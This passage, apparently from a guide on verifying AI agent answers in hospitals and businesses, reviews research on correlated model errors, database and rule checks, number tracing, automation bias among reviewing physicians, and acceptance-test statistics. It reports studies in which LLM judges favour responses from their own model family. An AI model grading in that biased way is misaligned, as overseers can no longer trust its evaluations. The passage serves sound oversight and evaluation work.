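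For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The comparison favours the single model because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. An organisation that hasn't tested the models on its own questions doesn't know which to choose. Voting can also beat every individual model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

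How often two models make the same mistake can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took science questions that at least one of two models got wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs. A hospital should therefore test candidate models on its own past questions and see how often they fail together before choosing a pair.

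### Judges that favour their own family

A model reviewing text may be too lenient if a related model wrote it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare each other's responses, producing 9,312 judgments. A family with better responses will win more often even without favouritism, so the researchers compared the support each family's responses received from its own judge with the support they received from the other three.

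Each model family's own judge was more favourable to that family's responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for human ratings of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it, because the judges assigned about twice as much probability to words in their own family's responses as to words in other responses.

The bias varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. Neither study measured how many factual errors a lenient judge would let through.

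In Awuni and colleagues' test, the order of the responses had a larger effect than model family. Swapping the two responses changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons. A system that asks a model to choose between two answers should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat conflicting choices as undecided.

### Gains, overturned answers and cost

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* directly tested the benefit of a second model, but on software and technical writing rather than medicine. It compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, with those by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

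Two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from the original model, because the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the original model, so a cheap second model may add little.

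A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On SNLI, the nine-model vote got 65 fewer items right per 1,000 than the best judge, so it must have overruled at least that many of the judge's correct answers. Song also cites earlier research in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback.

When most answers are already right, a reviewer that rarely spoils a right answer can still add more errors than it fixes. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 25 of these but also spoils 4% of the 950 right answers, or 38, so the number of wrong answers rises from 50 to 63. It is safer for the reviewer to flag a problem and trigger a new search or human review than to rewrite the answer.

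Each additional review needs at least one more model call. Artsi and colleagues report that agentic designs and models that reason at length often use two to four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and that a response can take 5 to 10 seconds. A nine-model panel like Kohli's would need nine calls to get the equivalent of about two independent votes.

Companies already sell such checks. Song notes that OpenAI has released tools that let a different model review work inside coding assistants, and Hobbs and Hinson's company combines three models to check claims. Neither example shows how much a second model improves an agent that answers questions from an organisation's documents.

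### Comparing an answer with a database

A database isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. *Grading the Graders* (2026) classifies checks by who or what sets the condition that an answer must meet. It calls another model's answer "external but not independent", because both models produce errors in the same way. A measured value or a known correct answer provides an independent test. Recalculating a figure falls in between, because it can verify the arithmetic but not the original numbers.

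A model can miss many drug interactions that databases catch. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that compared GPT-4 with three interaction databases, using real patients' medication lists. The standard method, based on the databases, identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 identified 80. For drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval, the standard method identified 85 and GPT-4 identified 8, or 19 when the prompt asked specifically about this risk. The comparison favours the databases because they supplied the standard, and GPT-4 is an old model. Even so, a hospital can avoid relying on a model's memory by having software look up the interactions and the model explain them.

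To check a dose this way, software has to extract the drug, the dose and the patient's kidney function, convert any brand name to a standard code, and find the matching row. If it extracts the wrong kidney function or matches the wrong drug, a wrong answer can pass the check even when the database is correct. If there is no matching row, the software should send the question to a pharmacist instead of counting the answer as a pass.

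### What fixed rules can catch

A fixed rule tests a condition that software can check without interpreting text. The table applies five common rules to drug X, with an invented limit of 20 mg.

| Rule | Answer it stops | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The starting dose must not exceed 20 mg | "Start at 100 mg" | 10 mg for a patient with reduced kidney function |
| Every dose must have an approved unit | "Start at 5" | "Start at 10 mg" |
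| Totals must add up | "5 mg twice a day, 15 mg in total" | "10 mg twice a day, 20 mg in total" |
| Dates must be in order | "Started on 10 May, increased on 3 May" | Two wrong dates in the right order |
| Every number must come from an input | "Start at 7.5 mg" | A real figure that applies to other patients |

Units need special care when sources come from several countries. Artsi and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that US laboratories report as a percentage and European ones in mmol/mol. A result of 48 mmol/mol is about 6.5%. If a model copied it as "48%", a rule on plausible values would reject it. Abbreviations are harder to check because "OD" can mean "once daily" in the UK and "right eye" in North America. A hospital could require answers to spell out ambiguous abbreviations.

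The same kinds of rules work for business reports. Software can add up regional sales and compare the result with the stated total, or reject a contract summary in which the end date comes before the start date.

Rules catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated, and broad rules raise many false alarms. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between roughly half and 96% of medication safety alerts. A dose limit adjusted for kidney function would therefore be more useful than a low limit for every patient.

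### Tracing every number to its input

Boulanger's system, MedROAD V3, applies number tracing to alerts for cardiac intensive care. Every five minutes it estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from monitor readings, test results and other hospital data. If the risk exceeds a threshold, Claude writes a three-sentence alert, which the software then checks:

1. It extracts each number in the alert.
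2. It looks for that number among the values supplied to the model, allowing for rounding and percentages.
3. It divides the count of matched numbers by the count of all numbers.
4. If the result is below 0.90, it discards the alert and fills in a fixed template instead.

A separate check rejects alerts that have the wrong number of sentences or contain demographic terms.

In a test on 180 alerts generated from past patients' data, the two checks accepted 173 and rejected seven. All seven rejections were mistakes. Four alerts contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the software flagged "white" as a demographic term. The other three mentioned the next 12 hours, which was the correct forecast period but wasn't on the list of supplied values. Boulanger fixed both faults but doesn't report how often the checks catch real errors, such as invented figures.

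The 0.90 threshold also lets through an alert with ten numbers if only one is invented, because the alert scores exactly 0.90. This matters little for alerts with two or three numbers, because a single mismatch is enough to reject them. Every number in a longer answer about doses should have to match.

Number tracing is designed to prevent invented figures, but Boulanger states that it doesn't prevent misinterpretation. An alert can quote every value correctly and score 1, yet still contain an unsafe conclusion. The tested version of MedROAD V3 had two faults that could produce misleading alerts even though the numbers matched. Its software labelled changes in test results as "rising" even when they were falling, so the model could report a fall in troponin, a marker of heart damage, as a rise. The fixed template could also list a factor that lowered the patient's risk as a main reason for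 a high score.

The previous version of MedROAD instead checked clinical content through web searches. Boulanger reports that this reduced hallucinations from about 10% to about 3% and dosing errors by 50% to 60%, but made responses take three to five times as long. MedROAD V3 doesn't include the web searches. Number tracing covers figures that are missing from the input, while a web search can also test statements about drugs and guidelines that contain no figures. Neither check is likely to establish which version of a hospital's internal protocol is in force.

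### Looking up the protocol's current version

"10 mg, per hospital protocol" passes most of these rules. The dose is below the general limit, has a valid unit and comes from a document the agent retrieved. The error becomes visible when software looks up the protocol's current version:

1. The agent attaches the identifier and version of the cited document to its answer, in this case the drug X protocol from 2021.
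2. Software finds the same identifier in the hospital's document register, which lists the 2025 version as current.
3. The versions differ, so the software blocks the answer and gives the agent the 2025 protocol.
4. The agent writes a new answer, "Start at 5 mg", and the system repeats its checks.

A second model with access to all three documents might also flag the dates, but it could miss them on another run. The lookup makes the same comparison every time and needs no extra model call unless it finds a mismatch.

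The lookup depends on someone updating the register when the protocol changes. It also needs a rule that every dose must cite a protocol, because an answer based on the trial abstract would have no protocol version to compare. The lookup doesn't check the dose itself, so it would miss a wrong dose if the agent cited the 2025 protocol but copied 10 mg from its row for normal kidneys. To catch that error, the hospital would also need to look up the approved dose for the patient's level of kidney function.

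## Review by people

"10 mg, per hospital protocol" can pass every automated check and reach a pharmacist or doctor if the hospital has no software to look up the protocol's current version. That person could open the link, notice that the document dates from 2021 and look for a newer one. But in experiments, reviewers often accept wrong advice. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when evidence against it is available.

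### Three ways to organise review

A hospital can have people read every answer, only the answers that automated checks flag, or a random sample.

| | Every answer | Flagged answers only | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer receives | Each draft and its sources, before release | The draft, the suspect sentence and the reason for the flag | A sample of answers, usually after release |
| Reviewer does | Compares the draft with the question and the sources | Decides whether the flag is right and searches again if necessary | Researches the question separately and grades the answer |
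| Reviewer returns | An approved, corrected or rejected draft | A corrected answer or a cleared flag | A count of errors by type, and corrections for anyone who used a wrong answer |
| Errors within reach | All kinds, if the reviewer notices them | Only errors in flagged answers | All kinds, but only in the sample |

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 answers a month, 50 of them wrong. Automated checks flag 100 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones. Each review takes 4.5 minutes, the average time clinicians needed to edit an AI-drafted note in a simulation described in *For the record*.

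Reading all 1,000 answers takes 75 hours, and the reviewer sees all 50 wrong ones. Reading only the flagged answers takes 7.5 hours, but the reviewer never sees the 20 wrong answers that passed the checks, which would include the 10 mg answer. Reading everything doesn't always stop more errors, though. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 answers and catches 60% of the errors stops 30, the same number as a perfect reviewer of the flagged answers.

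An audit of 50 random answers takes less than four hours. The sample contains two or three wrong answers on average, so the audit corrects very little, but its purpose is to measure errors, including those the checks missed. If the auditor draws all 50 from the 900 unflagged answers, 20 of which are wrong, the sample will contain no errors about a third of the time. The hospital would need to combine several months of audits to get a useful estimate of how many errors the checks miss.

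Omissions are hard to find however review is arranged because, as *For the record* points out, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Review can still remove many errors. The same article cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how incorrect advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed up to six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Graders scored the answers without knowing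 which group each physician was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen the planted errors.

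Reviewers also miss errors in drafts they are about to send under their own names. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct an error adequately. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

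An experiment with cited answers is closer to the hospital's use of its agent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an agent that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

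Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them in cases where CORA was wrong. The citations heavily influenced whether they changed their minds.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer after starting wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
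| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. A physician who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to judge that its citations didn't support it. The study also had no version without citations, so it doesn't show how much of the effect the citations caused.

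Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, so a careful reader could in principle have noticed the mismatch. The hospital's reviewer has a harder task, because the superseded protocol does list 10 mg. The reviewer would need to see the protocol's title and date, which the experimenters deliberately withheld.

### Effects of training and experience

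All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output. This training didn't prevent automation bias, and because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether it reduced the bias. Awareness of hallucinations is also common among physicians. In a survey cited by Heydari and Alavi, 91.8% said they had come across AI hallucinations.

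Experience helps more clearly, although the best evidence comes from image reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
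|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown the benefit of experience. But even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by more than a third when the suggestion was wrong.

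The accuracy of advice may matter more than whether it is labelled as AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. A hospital would therefore face a similar risk if a pharmacist received a wrong draft from a junior colleague instead of an agent.

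### Experts checking research reports

Reviewers of research reports can miss errors even in their own specialty. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports. The specialists had proposed the questions the reports covered, and each had published peer-reviewed research on the subject of their questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full payment depended on passing them.

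Reviewers judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so a reviewer who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Because so many claims contained errors, the study tests fault-finding rather than simulating ordinary review. The result also shows how difficult the task is, since checking one claim can take hours and a report can contain hundreds.

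The specialists did better when an agent challenged their verdicts. The agent checked each claim separately and, if it disagreed, submitted its own verdict with evidence. The specialist then decided which case was stronger. After one round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, and after two more rounds with stronger agents it reached 90.9%. No group re-examined the claims without an agent, so some of the gain could come from looking at them again.

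In the first round, the specialists kept about 83% of their correct verdicts when the agent was wrong, while the physicians using CORA kept 65%. The tasks differ too much to show why, but the specialists had a written justification to examine and were told to accept a change only if the evidence for it was better.

This procedure has the same weakness as reading only flagged answers. When the specialist and the agent both got a claim wrong, nobody corrected it. Such claims made up 11.2% of the hidden tests in the first round. The work also took more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims, although later rounds took less time because fewer disagreements remained.

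### When people and AI do better than either alone

People often perform better with AI help than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The studies below used different tasks and scores, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Study | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people without AI |
| 58 trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above people with AI |
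| 46 physicians, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |
| Fact-checking of Gemini's answers | 80.6% | 91.3% | 87.7% |

The first row comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, with figures reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The two-point gain could be due to chance. The second row comes from a randomised trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which access to a model raised scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. Training might explain part of the difference between the two trials, but so might the newer trial's much lower starting score. CORA's 87.5% is calculated from the published counts of right and wrong decisions.

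*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI advice, whether they received it as a first or a second opinion. Neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

Combining AI and human fact-checking did give a better result in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which tested 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. An AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the majority. Software accepted the AI's verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people.

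On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Showing the people search results and evidence, but not the AI's verdict, raised it to 91.3%, which implies they got about 85% of the 280 sentences right.

The physicians using CORA saw its answer on every question, including those it was best at. In the fact-checking study, people judged only the sentences on which they were better than the AI, and they did not see its conclusion. Several people rated each sentence, and their mistakes overlapped only partly with the AI's. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people's errors must differ from the AI's in this way for the combined result to be better than either's alone.

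But people never saw most of the AI's mistakes. The accuracy figures imply about 236 wrong verdicts, but only about 111 of them were on the 280 low-confidence sentences that people reviewed. The AI reached the other 125 with high confidence, like the hospital agent's 10 mg.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Fluent writing can make a wrong answer more believable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says this distinguishes language models from older automated advice, which came without a natural-language explanation. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which a model's explanations containing errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. For the hospital, "10 mg is appropriate because it limits accumulation" would sound more convincing than "10 mg" but would be no safer.

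Citations can also make people trust an answer more. Research cited by Chanda and colleagues found this effect even when the citations were chosen at random. A link encourages readers to assume that someone has checked it. A cited passage can also be about the right drug without answering the question, and the physicians using CORA didn't reliably notice when this happened.

Reviewers have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. In the experiments with planted errors in medical advice, the groups that received errors had them in 22% to 50% of their drafts. If an agent's error rate after automated checks is 2%, a pharmacist reads about 49 correct answers for every wrong one. The experiments may therefore overestimate how alert reviewers would be in daily work. A low error rate still reduces the chances for harm, but reviewers may find the remaining errors harder to catch.

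Time pressure can make the effects of wrong AI advice worse even if it doesn't make people follow that advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage exceeded 25%. This rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but the estimates moved further from the truth. These results are descriptive because the remaining sample was too small for the planned statistical tests.

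AI drafts can create time pressure for reviewers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for messages that staff never answered, which made up 80% of the total. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can add to physicians' editing. Reviewers have a strong incentive to skim when checking a draft would take longer than writing the answer themselves.

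People may also lose the skills they need for checking, but the evidence is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which people who worked with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. This suggests a new pharmacist who always starts from the agent's draft may never learn to find a dose on their own, but it doesn't show that an experienced pharmacist would lose the ability.

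These problems may be smaller in some real settings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* analysed physicians' notes from a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted with consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, so the analysis found no sign that physicians were copying its assessments. It didn't test whether physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

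### Designs that help reviewers

Showing the source passage beside each claim makes checking easier, but it works best when the reviewer doesn't also see a verdict. In Jain and colleagues' tests, showing only the evidence helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made them rely on the AI too much. As the raters improved with practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and the more suggestive displays became harmful. An organisation should therefore retest its display as reviewers gain experience.

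The hospital's display should show the document's title, date and status next to the passage, along with any retrieved passage that contradicts it. A pharmacist who sees "2021, superseded: 10 mg" beside "2025, current: 5 mg" can resolve the conflict immediately. No trial discussed above tested whether showing dates or conflicting passages reduces automation bias.

In another design, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since physicians using CORA committed to an answer first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. The reviewer also has to repeat the agent's work, so a hospital might reserve this design for high-risk drugs. Software could then compare the pharmacist's dose with the agent's and send any disagreement to a second pharmacist,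 rather than let the first pharmacist change the answer alone.

A warning attached to individual answers can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three models from different families produced the ratings.

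The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. A green light can also be wrong. If all three models relied on the superseded protocol, 10 mg would get a green light, and the reviewer might then check the dose less carefully.

Planted errors can measure how vigilant reviewers are. If the hospital adds 20 known errors to the pharmacists' queue over a month and they catch 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including superseded protocols and missing warnings, and software must block them from reaching patients. Huang and colleagues show that hidden tests can reveal poor performance, but not that the tests improve it. The specialists did badly even though they knew about the tests. None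 of the trials above tested whether planted errors make clinicians more careful.

For severe cases, a hospital could require two reviewers. In the fact-checking study, a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual ratings. That supports using more than one reviewer, but each sentence had about five or six ratings on average, and the raters weren't clinicians. Two reviewers can also make the same mistake. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (Parkington, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 6% to 20% in screening medical research, and notes that omissions persist even when two people review each item.

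A second reviewer, like a second model, should judge the answer before seeing the first verdict. None of the experiments above tested double review of language-model answers about severe clinical cases.

### Invented material in official and reviewed work

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report that Deloitte had written for its employment department at a cost of about A$440,000. The report examined a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references in it to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations.

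A search for each title could have exposed the invented works. A reviewer would have had to open the judgment and look for the quoted words to catch the quotation. Both checks are small but easy to skip if the author and the client each rely on the other to do them.

The evidence about Elsa is weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced this assistant for its staff in June 2025, and CNN reported the following month that current and former employees said it had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he hadn't heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The employees' accounts show that some staff caught errors, but they don't establish how often Elsa made them or whether any influenced a decision about a drug.

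A case from January 2026 is better documented because outsiders can look up the references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and listed about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of them. Expert reviewers had assessed every paper before acceptance. The organisers responded that incorrect references didn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Conference reviewers concentrate on methods and results and seldom look up every reference, but software could check whether each one exists.

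## Deciding whether the output is reliable enough for a clinical or business decision

Some wrong answers will get through any set of checks. Before an organisation lets people act on its agent's answers, it has to estimate how many errors remain, test that estimate on its own questions and decide how many it can accept.

### How many errors remain after the checks

Suppose the hospital's agent writes reports that contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. (All figures in this example are invented.) A claim check flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. Pharmacists review the 135 flagged claims, 40 wrong and 95 right, and correct 36 of the wrong ones. That leaves 14 errors, 4 that the pharmacists didn't correct and 10 that the check didn't flag, for a residual error rate of 1.4%.

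In general, the number of errors remaining is

E × (1 − c × r),

where E is the number of wrong claims, c is the share of them that the check catches, and r is the share of those that reviewers correct. Here that gives 50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 14.

This estimate assumes that the check can detect every kind of error. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong claims faithfully repeat outdated sources, as "10 mg, per hospital protocol" does. The check passes all 20 because the cited documents support them. If it works as before on the other 30, the number of wrong claims remaining is 20 + 30 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 28.

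| | Check can detect all 50 errors | 20 errors repeat outdated sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 40 | 24 |
| Right claims flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Claims people review | 135 | 119 |
| Errors corrected | 36 | about 22 |
| Errors remaining | 14 (1.4%) | about 28 (2.8%) |
| 20-claim reports with at least one error | 25% | 44% |

In the second case, the pharmacists have less to review even though twice as many errors get through, so a short list of flagged claims is not evidence of good quality.

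The last row assumes that errors are independent. A report is free of errors only if all 20 claims are right, so at the lower error rate of 1.4%, the share of reports with at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰, or about 25%. In practice, errors tend to cluster. The 1,000 claims come from 50 reports, and the 14 errors could fall in 14 different reports (28% of the total) or in only two or three.

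A team can use the same arithmetic to see which improvement would help most. In the second case, a better claim check that caught 90% of the errors it can detect would remove only about three more. Looking up each protocol's current version would cut the total from 28 to about 13 if it corrected 15 of the 20 outdated claims. The result also depends on the reviewers. If they corrected 60% of the flagged errors instead of 90%, about 36 errors would remain. Physicians in several of the experiments on automation bias did no better than 60%.

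### Grading errors by severity

A rate of 1.4% doesn't show how serious the errors are, so an organisation should grade errors by their likely consequences and set a separate limit for each grade. The limits below are invented.

| Grade | Clinical example | Business example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The wrong year for the drug X trial | A misspelt supplier name | 5% of answers |
| Moderate | No mention of rechecking kidney function after a week | A sales summary that omits one small region | 1% of answers |
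| Severe | 10 mg for a patient with reduced kidney function | Tax advice based on a repealed rule | 0.1% of answers |

To judge whether a limit is low enough, the hospital can convert it into a number of errors. If the agent gives 1,000 answers a month, a 0.1% limit allows one severe error a month, or 12 a year. If staff notice half of them before the patient takes the drug, six patients a year receive a wrong dose. Whether that is acceptable is a judgment for the hospital's clinical leaders, and it depends partly on how many wrong doses patients receive without the agent.

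### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test measures the agent's errors on the organisation's own questions against error limits set beforehand. The questions should come from a record of what staff ask and include some that the documents can't answer, some with a false premise, and some for which an old version of the right document still exists. One urology system that Heydari and Alavi describe passed a test of this kind by identifying the disease "Aadhises" as invented and declining to answer.

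A hospital testing an agent should include extra questions on rare but dangerous topics, then weight the results by how often each type of question occurs in practice. Suppose 90% of real questions are routine, with a 1% error rate, and 10% concern dialysis, with a 10% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, but a test with equal numbers of each would give 5.5% without weighting. The hospital should also report the two groups separately, because the error rate for dialysis questions is much higher than the average, and it might bar the agent from answering them.

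Testers also have to count the facts the agent leaves out. Experts should list what an answer must contain before they see it. Heydari and Alavi's review includes a study that tested eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy scenarios. In that study, 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications, the conditions that make a drug unsafe for a patient.

Two experts should grade each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They shouldn't see the agent's confidence score or the claim check's verdict, because people tend to follow a verdict they have seen. They should also look up the answer themselves instead of starting from the agent's citations. An expert who opens the linked protocol will find a dose of 10 mg, but the dose in the current protocol is 5 mg.

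If pharmacists will review the agent's drafts in daily use, the hospital should include that review in the test and grade the text they approve. The pharmacists should work at their normal pace and not know which drafts belong to the test. The hospital should also grade the original drafts. Otherwise it can't tell whether a good result came from the agent or from the pharmacists' extensive corrections.

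### How many claims to test

A clean result from a small test says little. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance that n claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the test must be large enough that a system with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

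The test therefore requires 299 claims with no errors. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick estimate, in this case 300. If there are one or two errors, the test must include more claims to support the same conclusion.

| Error rate to rule out | Claims needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

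The 299-claim test requires checking relatively few claims, but it often fails agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74%. Allowing up to two errors in 628 claims raises these chances to about 39% and 97%. The hospital has to choose the number of claims and permitted errors in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence.

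Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-claim test by luck. If the team makes trivial changes and tries again with new questions, the agent's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Testing for severe errors quickly becomes impractical. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of answers contain one requires checking 2,995 answers and finding no severe errors. At 15 minutes of expert time each, that takes about 750 hours, not counting second opinions. A hospital is unlikely to do this for every group of drugs. It can instead restrict what the agent can do, for example by letting it state a dose only when software has copied that dose from the approved database. The test then mostly has to cover how the software matches the drug and the patient.

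### Why claims from one report count for less

Claims in the same report are not independent. If the agent picks the wrong protocol at the start, it may get the starting dose, the maximum dose and the monitoring schedule all wrong. Checking 300 claims, 20 from each of 15 reports, may therefore not be enough to rule out a 1% error rate, even if 300 independent claims would be.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

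n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. Kohli used the same formula to convert nine models into about two effective votes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims are worth only 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 103 independent ones. A clean result would then show that the error rate is below 2.9%, not below 1%. To reach the equivalent of 299 independent claims, the hospital would need 44 reports.

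The hospital can't estimate how strongly errors cluster from a test that finds none, so it has to take the correlation from earlier audits. If there are no earlier audits, it can count whole reports instead of claims. It would need 299 reports without a severe error to show that fewer than 1% of reports contain one. The error rate per report is often more useful than the rate per claim, since the doctor acts on the whole report.

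Separate reports can also share a cause of error. Fifty questions about drug X may all depend on one protocol, so the agent could get all 50 right or all 50 wrong. A test should therefore cover many documents as well as many questions.

### Testing again after a change

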